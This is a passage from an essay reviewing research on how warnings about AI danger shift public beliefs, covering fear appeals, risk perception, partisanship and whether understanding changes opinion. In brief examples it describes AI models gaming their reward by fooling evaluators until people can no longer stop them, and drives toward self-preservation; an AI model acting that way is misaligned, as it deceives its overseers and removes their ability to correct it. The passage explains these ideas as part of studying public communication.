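The messages also differed. Paul's article argued for one side, so a reader it persuades should move toward that side. Kahan's two paragraphs supported both sides, and readers could reasonably move in either direction depending on which they found more important. The results also depend on how researchers group people. In the part of Kahan's second experiment that had no named experts, liberals and conservatives moved in the same direction by almost exactly the same amount, about 0.07 points on a six-point scale, even though individualists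 and communitarians moved apart.

If both researchers are right, a one-sided warning about AI would make most groups somewhat more worried, while a balanced debate might divide them. Either result could change depending on who the speakers are.

### What would settle it for AI

To find out, researchers could measure people's values and party loyalties, then randomly assign them to a warning, a balanced discussion or an unrelated video. They would also need to vary who delivers the warning. The results would count against Coppock if opposed groups moved in opposite directions after the one-sided warning, and against Kahan if they moved together after both the warning and the balanced discussion.

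The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the warning raises one party's average estimate of the danger by five points and lowers the other's by five, and answers have a standard deviation of 30 points. Researchers would need about 560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting each shift separately. Two parties and two videos would require about 2,250 people in total, and every further video or speaker would add more than a thousand. Kahan's first experiment had about 350 people in the whole group that received information.

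As of 2025, there was little sign that worry about AI had become partisan in the United States. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. Four years earlier, Republicans had been noticeably more worried than Democrats. But in 2025, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 36% of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, so this gap may reflect trust in the administration more than views about AI.

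Supporters of the two parties might worry about different things, or have become equally worried for different reasons, so their equal levels of concern don't prove that they respond to warnings in the same way. But there does not yet seem to be a strong party cue about how afraid to be. Kahan's second experiment suggests that if leading politicians took opposite sides on AI danger, their supporters could follow them quickly.

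### When people have already heard the argument

Earlier exposure to the case for AI danger can distort all these comparisons. Suppose that hearing the case for the first time raises a person's concern by one point on a ten-point scale, that the effect doesn't fade, and that hearing it again adds nothing. In an experiment where 10% of people have heard the case before, a talk would raise average concern by 0.9 points. Three years later, when 70% have heard it, the same talk would raise average concern by only 0.3 points.

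The argument would have raised the whole public's concern by 0.7 points before the second experiment began. Researchers would miss this rise because the comparison group had already heard the argument. Someone comparing the two experiments might then wrongly conclude that the talk had lost most of its power, or that the public had grown tired of warnings.

Pretreatment can also look like partisan resistance. If 90% of one party's supporters have already heard the argument and only 30% of the other's have, the talk will move the first group by 0.1 points and the second by 0.7. The first group would seem closed-minded, although its members had accepted the argument earlier. Asking people beforehand what they have heard would help, but many won't remember where they heard an idea.

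A cleaner test would use an argument that is new to both groups. Kahan came close with nanotechnology, since more than 80% of his participants had heard little or nothing about it. Such people would be much harder to recruit for an experiment on AI danger after years of news about AI, and those who were recruited would be unusual in other ways.

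## Fear, dread and the sense that something can be done

People who warn about a danger usually want their listeners to be at least a little afraid. Fear is unpleasant, and a frightened person can relieve it either by dealing with the danger or by not thinking about it. A frightening talk might therefore lead one listener to write to her representative and another to change the subject. Warnings differ in this way from most messages in persuasion research, such as arguments for a flat tax, which few people find upsetting enough to avoid thinking about.

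### What makes a danger frightening

In the 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and a group of students both put nuclear power first, while risk experts put it twentieth. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League's members ranked them twenty-second.

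Slovic explained the disagreement in *Perception of risk* (1987), a review of this research. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year. Laypeople could estimate yearly deaths fairly well when asked, but their rankings depended more on the kind of danger than on yearly deaths. When researchers had people rate hazards on many qualities, two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences. Dread mattered more. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

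Most polls about AI measure how concerned people are rather than how they rate these qualities, so the positions in the last two columns are guesses.

| Dimension | What raises it | The chatbot Dana uses at work | An AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | People cannot control the danger, did not choose it, and could die in large numbers | Low | Very high |
| Unfamiliarity | The danger is new, invisible or delayed, and scientists do not understand it well | Moderate and falling | Very high |

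A takeover as Paul Christiano describes it has nearly every quality that made Slovic's participants fear nuclear power. But Slovic compared hazards that people accepted as real. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is science fiction can agree that it would be dreadful without worrying about it. Slovic's comparisons also don't show that a speaker can increase listeners' worry about a hazard by making it sound more dreadful.

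### How liking a technology affects judgments of its risks

Very dangerous technologies that stay in use tend to be useful, because people would otherwise ban or abandon them. Yet the more beneficial people think a technology is, the safer they usually think it is. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suggested that both judgments come from the same "affect", a feeling that something is good or bad. A person using the affect heuristic judges both the risks and the benefits of nuclear power by her overall feeling about it, instead of weighing the evidence.

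To test this, the researchers gave 219 students at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read only one type of claim: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The students rated both risks and benefits on ten-point scales before and after reading.

Among students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, the average risk rating fell from 7.48 to 6.61. Their average rating of its benefits also rose, from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. For all three technologies, reading that the benefits were high lowered students' average rating of the risks. Only two of the twelve combinations of text and technology went against the prediction. Students who read that nuclear power or preservatives had few benefits did not rate them as riskier.

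The effect was much less consistent in individual students. The texts changed the intended rating only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Some students may also have reasoned their way to the second judgment, for example by inferring that a safe industry is cheaper to run. Finucane and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't rule this out, but their other experiment makes it less likely to be the whole explanation. They asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 hazards and gave about half of them only five seconds per rating. The correlation between risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.37 in the hurried group and −0.12 in the group with no time limit. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07 respectively. Students seem to have relied more on their feelings when they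 had less time to think.

The affect heuristic could explain some of the side effects of AI warnings. Readers of the Doomsday packet came to think that AI was worse for society in general, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about extinction also made AI seem more capable of immediate harm. In both cases, readers may have felt worse about AI and let that feeling guide their answers. A lower opinion of AI after a talk is therefore weak evidence that listeners took in the danger the speaker described.

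The same process can work against a speaker. Dana likes the chatbot that helps her with invoices, and every hour it saves her may lower her estimate of AI's risks, even though its help with invoices is no evidence about whether later systems will escape control. A company can weaken the effect of *The AI Doc* on her by giving her a product she enjoys using, without mentioning catastrophe.

### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

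The communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain when frightened people act and when they look away. Her extended parallel process model, published in 1992, works like this:

1. A listener judges the threat: how serious it is, and how likely it is to affect her. If she thinks it trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
2. If the threat frightens her, she judges the recommended response. She considers whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy).
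3. If the answer to both is yes, she tries to control the danger and does what the speaker recommends.
4. If the answer to either is no, she tries to control her fear. She may avoid the subject, deny the danger, or decide that the speaker is manipulating her.

An anti-smoking advertisement may lead a smoker to throw away her cigarettes if she believes that they kill and that she can quit, but if she has already tried to quit five times, it may only make her change the channel.

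Christiano's lecture in Toronto proposed that developers slow down. But Dana isn't a developer, so unless she saw a way to influence the companies, the lecture would present her with a severe threat and nothing she could do about it.

In Witte's model, denial is one way to control fear, so people who have just heard that catastrophe is likely and unavoidable might lower their estimates of how likely it is. A researcher surveying them could wrongly conclude that the message hadn't frightened them.

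### Does frightening people work?

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, pooled experiments on 248 separate samples totalling 27,372 people. In each experiment, some people received a frightening message, while others received a milder message or none. On average, the frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations towards what the message recommended.

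The average effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could carry out the recommendation or that it would work, and 0.21 when it did neither. Messages without such assurances still had an effect, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. In the 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no better than moderate ones. Messages also worked better when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination, than when they recommended a habit such as regular exercise.

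The average age of the people behind these averages was about 23, and 202 of the 248 samples received messages about health. The effects also varied widely between experiments. The 0.43 and 0.21 come largely from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways besides their assurances.

The psychologists Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok think such averages are misleading. Their paper *Threatening communication* (2013) included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, rather than what they thought or intended. Only six studies qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (by 0.31 standard deviations), and higher efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high (by 0.71).

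If efficacy makes no difference when there is little threat, these figures imply that a threat without efficacy has an effect of 0.31 − 0.71, or −0.40. People who received a frightening message that offered no good response would then be less likely to act than people who received no frightening message. Six studies are too few to establish this, and Peters, Ruiter and Kok reported no reliable effect of threat when efficacy was low.

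In *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018), Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two colleagues concluded that frightening people changes their behaviour only in "specific, rare circumstances", and that people who doubt their ability to cope react defensively. According to the commentary *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, the argument rests partly on smokers' low confidence that they can quit.

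Both sides agree that people respond better when they think something can be done, so they mainly disagree about warnings that offer no solution. Kok and his colleagues make the fairer comparison, but they have very few studies. Their criticism also matters more for a health campaign, which has failed if smokers go on smoking, than for someone who wants the public to take AI danger seriously. That person may count a change in belief as a success, and the six studies did not measure belief.

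Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, later helped to separate the effects of the two kinds of assurance. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons that measured intentions or behaviour. Frightening messages had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they could take the action made almost no difference, with an effect of 0.29 when messages did so and 0.31 when they didn't. Messages that cast doubt on whether the action works still had an effect of 0.23, so the doubt did not do the damage that Witte's model suggests it would.

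Only one experiment in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection varied the two kinds of assurance separately, and its results are hard to explain. The experiment was about exercise and had 40 people in each comparison. According to the figures the researchers list, the frightening message had its largest effect, 1.42, when it included neither assurance, and no positive effect when it told people only that they were capable of exercising.

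Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for cancer but only 0.06 for environmental and social problems, which is the most discouraging result for people who warn about AI. The second figure rests on just eleven comparisons, but the gap has a plausible explanation. Someone who stops smoking lowers her own risk of cancer even if nobody else stops, whereas writing a letter about climate change or AI barely changes her own risk unless a great many other people act too.

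### The same warning with two endings

Suppose researchers make a three-minute video of Christiano's argument that AI could take control within three years. One version stops there. Another continues:

*A law requiring companies to be able to pause development would give researchers time to make these systems safe, and politicians pay attention when many voters write to them. Writing takes five minutes, and the address is below.*

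The appeal mentions the law and the politicians to show that the response would work, and the five minutes to show that viewers can manage it. Two other groups watch a video about volcanoes, with or without the same appeal at the end.

Afterwards, everyone rates how willing they are to write, from 0 to 10. Suppose that both volcano groups average 3.0 and that answers have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The two sets of research predict quite different results:

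| Source of the prediction | Warning alone | Warning with a response |
|---|---|---|
| Averages from Tannenbaum and colleagues | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Six studies in *Threatening communication* | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The 2.0 is the least certain number in the table because it depends on the implied figure of −0.40. All four numbers may be too far from 3.0, since they come mainly from health research. If AI is more like the environmental and social problems in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection, a warning would raise willingness by only about 0.15 points.

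If Dana sees the version without a response, she might be frightened for an evening and then decide that experts are always predicting disaster. The longer version gives her an alternative, but only if she finds it credible. She may doubt that anyone reads the letters, that the law would pass, or that companies in other countries would obey it. The speaker may share some of these doubts. A speaker who thinks a pause is unlikely can still say it is worth trying, but can't honestly be as reassuring as a doctor can be about a tetanus vaccine.

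Many online viewers may stop watching before they hear what can be done. Anyone who left the AI 2027 video early heard about the threat but missed the advice at the end.

### Do people shut out talk of extinction?

Some campaigners think extinction is too frightening to talk about. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws partly on terror management theory to argue that most people will dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies".

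Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in the 1980s. They argued that people know they will die and would be overwhelmed by this knowledge if they couldn't manage it. People who have just been thinking about death push the thought away, perhaps by finding fault with whatever prompted it. Later, when death is no longer on their minds, they defend the things that give their lives meaning, such as their country, religion or self-esteem. In a typical experiment, some people write about their own death and others about a different subject. Everyone then judges two essays, one praising their country and one criticising it. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will favour the patriotic author more strongly than the others do.

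In the Many Labs 4 project, laboratories repeated one of these experiments with more than 1,500 people. They did not find the effect, whether or not the theory's originators had advised on the procedure. Defenders of the theory replied that the project had departed from its registered plan by including laboratories with too few participants, and that the effect appeared in some analyses that excluded them. Excluding laboratories below a minimum size is fair if that minimum was set in advance. But researchers who try several analyses after seeing the results are more likely to find an effect by chance, so this reply succeeds only if a new experiment confirms the effect.

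Tannenbaum's collection allows a more direct test because it contains real warnings instead of writing exercises. In 89 of its 248 samples, the message contained the word "death". When researchers measured the result on the same day, these messages had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for the rest. Comparing the two figures directly gives a p-value of about 0.02, before any adjustment for the many other comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated the two effects as no different because their margins of error overlap, but the overlap is slight, and requiring none is too strict a test.

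So mentioning death may halve the immediate effect of a warning. This would fit the idea that people resist thinking about death, though evidently not enough to make the warning fail. More than two weeks later, the effects were 0.35 for warnings that mentioned death and 0.46 for those that didn't, but that gap is too small to mean much with only 27 samples.

Few people who read or hear warnings about AI seem to reject them immediately. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* raised readers' estimates of the risk of extinction more than anything else the Existential Risk Observatory tested in April 2023, and few people lowered their estimates after the Harvard talk.

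Those people had either agreed to read an article for pay or chosen to attend a talk. Anyone who can't bear to think about extinction could scroll past the video or stay at home, and such studies would not count them. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that few people search online for "AI extinction". That could be because people avoid the subject out of fear of death, but it could also be because most of them find the idea implausible or boring.

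### Making a remote danger feel close

A listener can also accept a warning without feeling that it has much to do with her. Psychologists call an event psychologically distant if it is far away in time or space, happens to other people, or seems unlikely. Such events tend to stay abstract. An AI takeover might feel distant to Dana even if Christiano tells her it could happen within three years, because nothing in her daily life resembles it.

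In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could make such risks feel closer. Their program asks participants about their lives, then writes the opening of a story in which a policy problem affects them. Participants continue the story themselves, and whenever they pause, the program suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

The stories were about risks unrelated to dangerous AI. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, some participants wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 people, some wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their day. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to read an expert-written story on the same subject, or to use the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

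The table shows the program's effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Compared with the expert-written story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| How close science funding cuts felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Support for science funding | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| How close a satellite attack felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Support for satellite security | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Both risks came to feel closer by almost the same amount, but support for policy rose much more for satellites than for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is because people already had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about thirty times as much news coverage in the previous two years. The program raised support by 0.32 compared with the expert-written story among participants who knew little about science funding, but had almost no effect among the rest. This resembles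 the Harvard result, in which newcomers' views shifted most.

This explanation remains uncertain because the researchers did not vary how settled people's opinions were. They also measured support differently, with two questions in the science experiment and seven in the satellite one. If the explanation is right, AI probably falls between the two topics. Like science funding, it has had years of heavy news coverage, but as of 2025, Americans' worry about it depended little on their party.

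Participants' comments suggest some limits to personal stories. One person found the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". In the science experiment, about 13% of the useful criticisms came from people who were so absorbed in their own predicament that they paid less attention to funding policy. Similarly, if Dana imagines losing her job to AI, she may look for a training course and never think about regulation.

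Nearly a quarter of the favourable comments on the satellite stories came from people who had worked out what they would do in an attack. Someone who imagines card payments failing can decide to keep some cash at home. A story about an AI takeover could feel just as immediate but leave the reader with nothing comparable to do.

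## Awareness compared with understanding

Maya and Tom both watch a recording of Paul Christiano's Toronto lecture. Each puts the chance of an AI takeover this century at 10% before watching and 60% afterwards. When a friend asks why, Maya explains that companies reward a model for scoring well, and that a model can learn to score well by fooling whoever marks it. She adds that a capable enough model might keep fooling people until they could no longer stop it. Tom says that the speaker looked worried and had helped invent the way chatbots are trained.

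A survey that measured only probability estimates would show the same change in Maya and Tom. But the fourth premise, that people understood more, is true only of Maya.

### How to test understanding

Researchers could separate the two by asking for an explanation, posing an unfamiliar case, or presenting evidence against the danger.

| Test | Question | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | How could an AI come to act against its makers' wishes? | Describes a model learning to game its marking | "It gets too clever" |
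| New case | A firm rewards an AI for closing customer complaints quickly. What might go wrong? | It closes complaints without solving them | It turns on the customers |
| Counterevidence | Researchers find a reliable way to read a model's plans. Does that change your estimate? | Lowers it, and says why | Isn't sure whether it matters |

The second row follows a definition that *Addressing Global Warming Denialism* (Rotman, Weber and Perkins, 2020) takes from research on teaching. By this definition, someone who understands an idea can apply it to new problems, while someone who has memorised it can only repeat it.

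Explanations take work to mark. When Rotman and his co-authors asked students how greenhouse gases cause global warming, two coders rated each answer from 1 to 5. Their initial agreement was only moderate, about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they had to discuss their differences. Multiple-choice questions take less work to mark, but they are also much easier to answer. In another of the team's experiments, people who had read nothing still answered an average of 6.8 out of 10 questions about the mechanism correctly, compared with 7.8 for people who had just read an explanation of it.

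A fair test must also be possible to pass while disagreeing with the speaker. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is close to zero, but he could presumably explain Christiano's argument better than Maya can.

### Does knowing more lead to the "right" attitude?

Scientists and officials have often assumed that people oppose technologies such as nuclear power because they don't understand them, and that education would win them over. Critics call this the deficit model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) examined it by combining 193 national surveys from 40 countries. Respondents had answered quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and given their opinions of science and particular technologies.

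The table shows how strongly knowledge was associated with favourable attitudes, after allowing for age, sex and education. A value of 0.14 means someone whose knowledge was one standard deviation higher tended to be 0.14 standard deviations more favourable.

| Knowledge of | Attitude to | Association |
|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 |
| General science | Genetically modified (GM) food | 0.03 |
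| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 |
| Biology and genetics | GM food | 0.07 |

(The last three figures come from adding up the coefficients in the researchers' model.)

The average across all subjects was 0.08, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the variation in attitudes. In *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024) later found an association of 0.16 between knowledge and attitudes to science in general across 144 countries. It was positive everywhere except Morocco. Their measure of knowledge was crude, though, since one of its three questions asked only whether people had heard of a vaccine.

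People who know more science tend to like science slightly more, perhaps because people who like it learn more about it. But we can't infer much from this about what they will think of any one disputed technology. Sturgis and his co-authors mention a study in which people who knew more about the science of biofuels thought them riskier.

With AI, the deficit model comes in two opposite versions. Someone who sells AI may assume that people fear it because they don't know how it works, while someone who campaigns against it may assume that people are calm for the same reason. Both expect a well-informed public to agree with them, but these surveys don't support either expectation.

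### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are poor judges of how much they understand. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out, step by step, how a device worked and rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, because writing the explanation exposed gaps people hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth.

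The illusion was much weaker for film plots. People generally know whether they can retell a story. Viewers of a video like the one about AI 2027 may be able to recount everything that happens in it, and could mistake this for knowing why an AI would behave that way.

It also makes confidence hard to interpret. Newcomers at the Harvard talk could have become surer of their estimates because they understood the argument or because they only felt that they did. We also can't rely on people's sense that an argument is good, because participants in the AI Impacts poll rated a dummy argument about music production among the most compelling.

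If people hold strong views because they overestimate their understanding, asking them to explain an issue might make them more moderate. A well-known 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and colleagues found this effect for political policies. In work published in 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiment three times and found that people became less sure of their understanding but kept their opinions.

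In a later study, *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019), Fernbach, Light and colleagues found that the more strongly Americans opposed GM food, the less they knew about science and genetics, and the better they thought they understood GM food. Results were similar in France and Germany, and for gene therapy. In a conference poster, *Consumer Understanding, Extremity, and Opposition to Genetically Modified Foods*, Fernbach and colleagues argued that part of the problem is that people don't recognise their own ignorance, and that education alone has not brought their views closer to those of scientists.

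Robinson (2019), in a response on the campaign site GMWatch titled *Are GM food opponents stupid?*, objected that the survey labelled opponents of GM food ignorant extremists and questioned whether the evidence supported this.

The comparison has a weakness. Participants rated their understanding of GM food, but the quiz tested them on science and genetics, with statements such as "All plants and animals have DNA". Someone may oppose GM food because of who owns the seeds or which weedkillers farmers use, know a great deal about both, and do badly on the quiz. That person might be right to claim a good understanding of the issue despite knowing little genetics.

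The pattern didn't appear for climate change either, so it isn't a general rule about people with extreme views. Whether it holds for AI would depend partly on who wrote the quiz. The people who score lowest on questions about how engineers train models could easily be different from those who score lowest on questions about how models might deceive their makers.

### What teaching the mechanism of global warming did

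Climate researchers have tested more directly whether understanding changes belief. Ranney and Clark, in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, began by asking 270 people in San Diego parks and college classes to explain how global warming works. Only 12% mentioned gases trapping heat. Nobody explained the central point, that energy reaches the Earth mostly as visible light but leaves as infrared, which greenhouse gases absorb. Yet 80% accepted that the planet was warming, so most of them were right without being able to explain why, as Tom might be about AI.

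Ranney and Clark then wrote a 400-word explanation of the mechanism. When 80 Berkeley students read it online, their average score for explaining global warming rose from 3.8 to 6.5 out of 9. Their acceptance that global warming is real and caused by people rose from 6.20 to 6.54 on a scale from 1 to 9. Understanding rose by 30% of its scale, and acceptance by 4%. In a smaller experiment with members of the public, conservatives' acceptance rose about as much as liberals'.

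However, people could become more convinced without learning the mechanism. Seven surprising statistics about the climate raised acceptance by about 0.4 points, even though people felt they knew less afterward. Misleading statistics, such as a slight cooling between 1940 and 1975, lowered acceptance among another group of Berkeley students.

These were mainly before-and-after results, but Michael Ranney and a group of German researchers later ran randomised experiments with comparison groups. In *Increasing People's Acceptance of Anthropogenic Climate Change with Scientific Facts*, Taube, Ranney and colleagues used the same 400 words in one experiment and a four-minute video of the explanation in another.

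| What people received | Score for explaining the mechanism (0–9) | Acceptance (1–9) |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the mechanism | 4.6 | 7.00 |
| Unrelated text | 2.2 | 6.97 |
| Video on the mechanism | 6.1 | rose by 0.20 |
| Video on the consequences | 2.9 | rose by 0.21 |
| No video | 2.4 | rose by 0.03 |

The text doubled people's scores but did not change their acceptance. The video about the consequences of climate change taught people almost nothing about the mechanism, yet it raised acceptance as much as the explanatory video did (the three video groups' gains did not differ significantly). Taube and his co-authors suggest that the gains may partly be a demand effect, since both videos made it clear that people are warming the planet.

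Rotman and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations, but their first experiment provides little support for that optimism. Average belief in global warming was 5.9 out of 7 among people who read about the mechanism, 5.8 among those who read about the consequences and 6.0 among those who read nothing. The researchers rely instead on the finding that people who said the study had changed their understanding also believed more strongly in global warming, especially if they were conservative. But the researchers randomly assigned only the texts, so people who were already inclined to believe may have been more likely to say that they had learned something.

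Most participants in these studies already accepted global warming, so there was little room for an explanation to persuade them. An explanation of AI danger might change more minds, because fewer people have made theirs up. The experiments show that people can learn a mechanism they couldn't explain before in a few minutes, and that researchers can detect this learning even when belief doesn't change. Measuring only belief would have missed what people learned from the German text.

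### Five myths and three missing caveats

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin found that a large audience didn't guarantee the understanding they wanted. On 11 May 2023, when "The AI Dilemma" had more than 1.6 million views on YouTube, they released a podcast episode to correct beliefs that they thought were getting in the way of progress. The notes to the Center for Humane Technology's *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023) list five:

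1. **AI will do more good than harm.** They replied that its benefits may never arrive if they "land in a broken, dysfunctional society".
2. **The way to make AI safe is to release it quickly and learn from its use.** They distinguished testing a product on real people from building it into services that society soon can't do without.
3. **We can't slow down, because China would overtake us.** They argued that the West's haste was helping China to catch up.
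4. **AI is just a tool.** They pointed out that a user could give GPT-4 a goal and have it make and carry out a plan.
5. **The main danger is bad people using AI.** They thought ordinary commercial use would do more damage.

Few of these beliefs are clear factual errors. Whether slowing down would help or hurt the West against China is a forecast on which well-informed people disagree. The first myth is a judgement about the whole future of the technology. A viewer could follow every step of "The AI Dilemma" and still hold all five beliefs, so a quiz based on this list would partly measure agreement with Harris and Raskin.

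The fifth correction would also surprise some people who fear AI. In Toronto, Christiano worried mainly about systems pursuing goals of their own, rather than about criminals or everyday commerce. Someone who watched both warnings and concluded that "AI is dangerous" would have missed the disagreement about why it is dangerous.

The episode notes give no survey figures, so it isn't clear how many viewers held these beliefs. It also isn't clear whether viewers got any of them from the talk, since most of the five were common arguments for developing AI quickly, which the talk had tried to rebut.

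Critics of the AI 2027 video complained instead that it left out what viewers would need to judge the forecast. Matt Reardon's critique focused mostly on the video's failure to make an argument, though he thought the team's MechaHitler video was better. Another critic asked whether people who finished the AI 2027 video would know that the forecast depends heavily on its authors' guesses; that, according to some reviewers, their model would give similar dates almost regardless of the data they put into it; and that the forecast extends a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, which several writers think is too flawed to support predictions.

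The same critic thought the video implied more agreement among experts than there was. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI.

The 80,000 Hours team acknowledged that some viewers had found the video too speculative or alarmist. It didn't answer the three points individually, but its description of its working methods is a partial defence. The team looks for stories it can attach technical points to, because stories keep people watching, and it asks technical advisers to check the script. A half-hour discussion of forecasting models would have been more informative per minute, but it surely wouldn't have matched the video's nearly nine million views.

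Still, viewers who don't know that the forecast relies on a trend in task length can't use new measurements of that trend to update their opinion of the forecast. A short questionnaire would show how serious the problem is. Researchers could ask viewers how AI 2027 arrived at its dates and let them choose between a calculation from data, the authors' judgement, a mixture of the two, and "the video didn't say".

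### Experts who know the arguments

Some AI safety researchers think people are sceptical of AI risk because they haven't encountered the arguments. Field's survey of 111 AI experts offers some support for this. Besides testing short texts on them, Field asked how well they knew various ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off.

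Only 21% said they knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). The gap was wider for scalable oversight, which means ways for people to supervise systems more capable than they are. Among experts familiar with that idea, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others.

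Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. That is possible, but a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and worrying about AI could also lead people to read about AI safety. About 9% of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship. They would be familiar with the ideas and concerned about the risks, so they alone could produce much of the correlation.

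Knowing a term is also different from understanding the idea. Most of the experts didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. The experts rated their own familiarity, so the illusion of explanatory depth could apply to them as well.

The most concerned experts were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could use the same survey to argue the opposite, that worry about AI comes from not knowing how it works. Evidence like this gives little support to either version of the deficit model.

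A better test would ensure that both sides understood each other, then check whether they agreed. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, organised one in spring 2023 and described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them "superforecasters" with excellent records of predicting world events. For eight weeks, the two groups read, wrote and argued with each other. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

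| Median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

At the end, the worried group's estimate was still more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding can't explain much of the gap. Many participants whose estimates changed gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard.

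The two groups were closer on longer-term questions. When the organisers asked about a wider range of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how fast the world can change, and explaining how AI systems are trained would not settle that.

These were 22 unusual people, chosen because they disagreed, and members of the public with no firm view would probably change their views more. AI has also advanced a great deal since 2023, which may have changed some participants' minds. But if understanding the arguments reliably led people to one conclusion, it should have brought the two groups' views closer together.

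### Is it enough to believe the right people?

Tom's position is more reasonable than it looks. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer couldn't explain how it damages cells, but they are still right to believe it. Nobody has time to study every danger, so it is often sensible to trust the people who have studied a particular one.

Maya's 60% isn't necessarily better founded than his. She understands one argument, as one advocate presented it. The superforecasters spent 80 hours on the same subject, and their estimates stayed near 0.1%. Maya can explain how a catastrophe could happen without knowing how likely it is, and understanding the mechanism clearly may even make her overconfident.

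However, trust works best when experts agree, as climate scientists do. On AI, Tom has to choose between Christiano and LeCun, and he chose the one he happened to watch. If he watches LeCun next week, he may go back to 10%. Maya would at least have a question to put to LeCun. Her belief therefore seems sturdier, but the research on global warming doesn't establish that it is, because the Berkeley students who saw misleading statistics hadn't been taught the mechanism first. An experiment that taught half the students the mechanism before showing them the statistics would test whether understanding protects people from being misled.

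Campaigners may not need the public to understand an issue well to get a law passed. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed a survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. Whether people had heard of the European Union's planned AI rules was linked mainly to how interested they were in AI and whether they looked for information about it. Whether they wanted legal requirements for AI was linked more to their politics and to whether they thought the planned rules were strict enough. The analysis doesn't establish causes, but it fits the common observation that voters can want the government to deal with a problem without following the details.

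The Center for Humane Technology says of *The AI Doc* that "clarity creates agency". Tom is as useful as Maya if clarity means everyone knowing that everyone else is worried too, but less useful if it means knowing what to ask for.

People who believe in a danger without understanding it can support the wrong remedy. In Ranney and Clark's first survey, 74% of people wrongly named ozone damage as a major cause of global warming. Someone who believes that might campaign against aerosol sprays and ignore coal. Similarly, if a politician proposed that every AI system should have an off switch, Tom might consider the problem solved, while Maya would want to know how anyone could tell when to use it.

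## How long a change lasts

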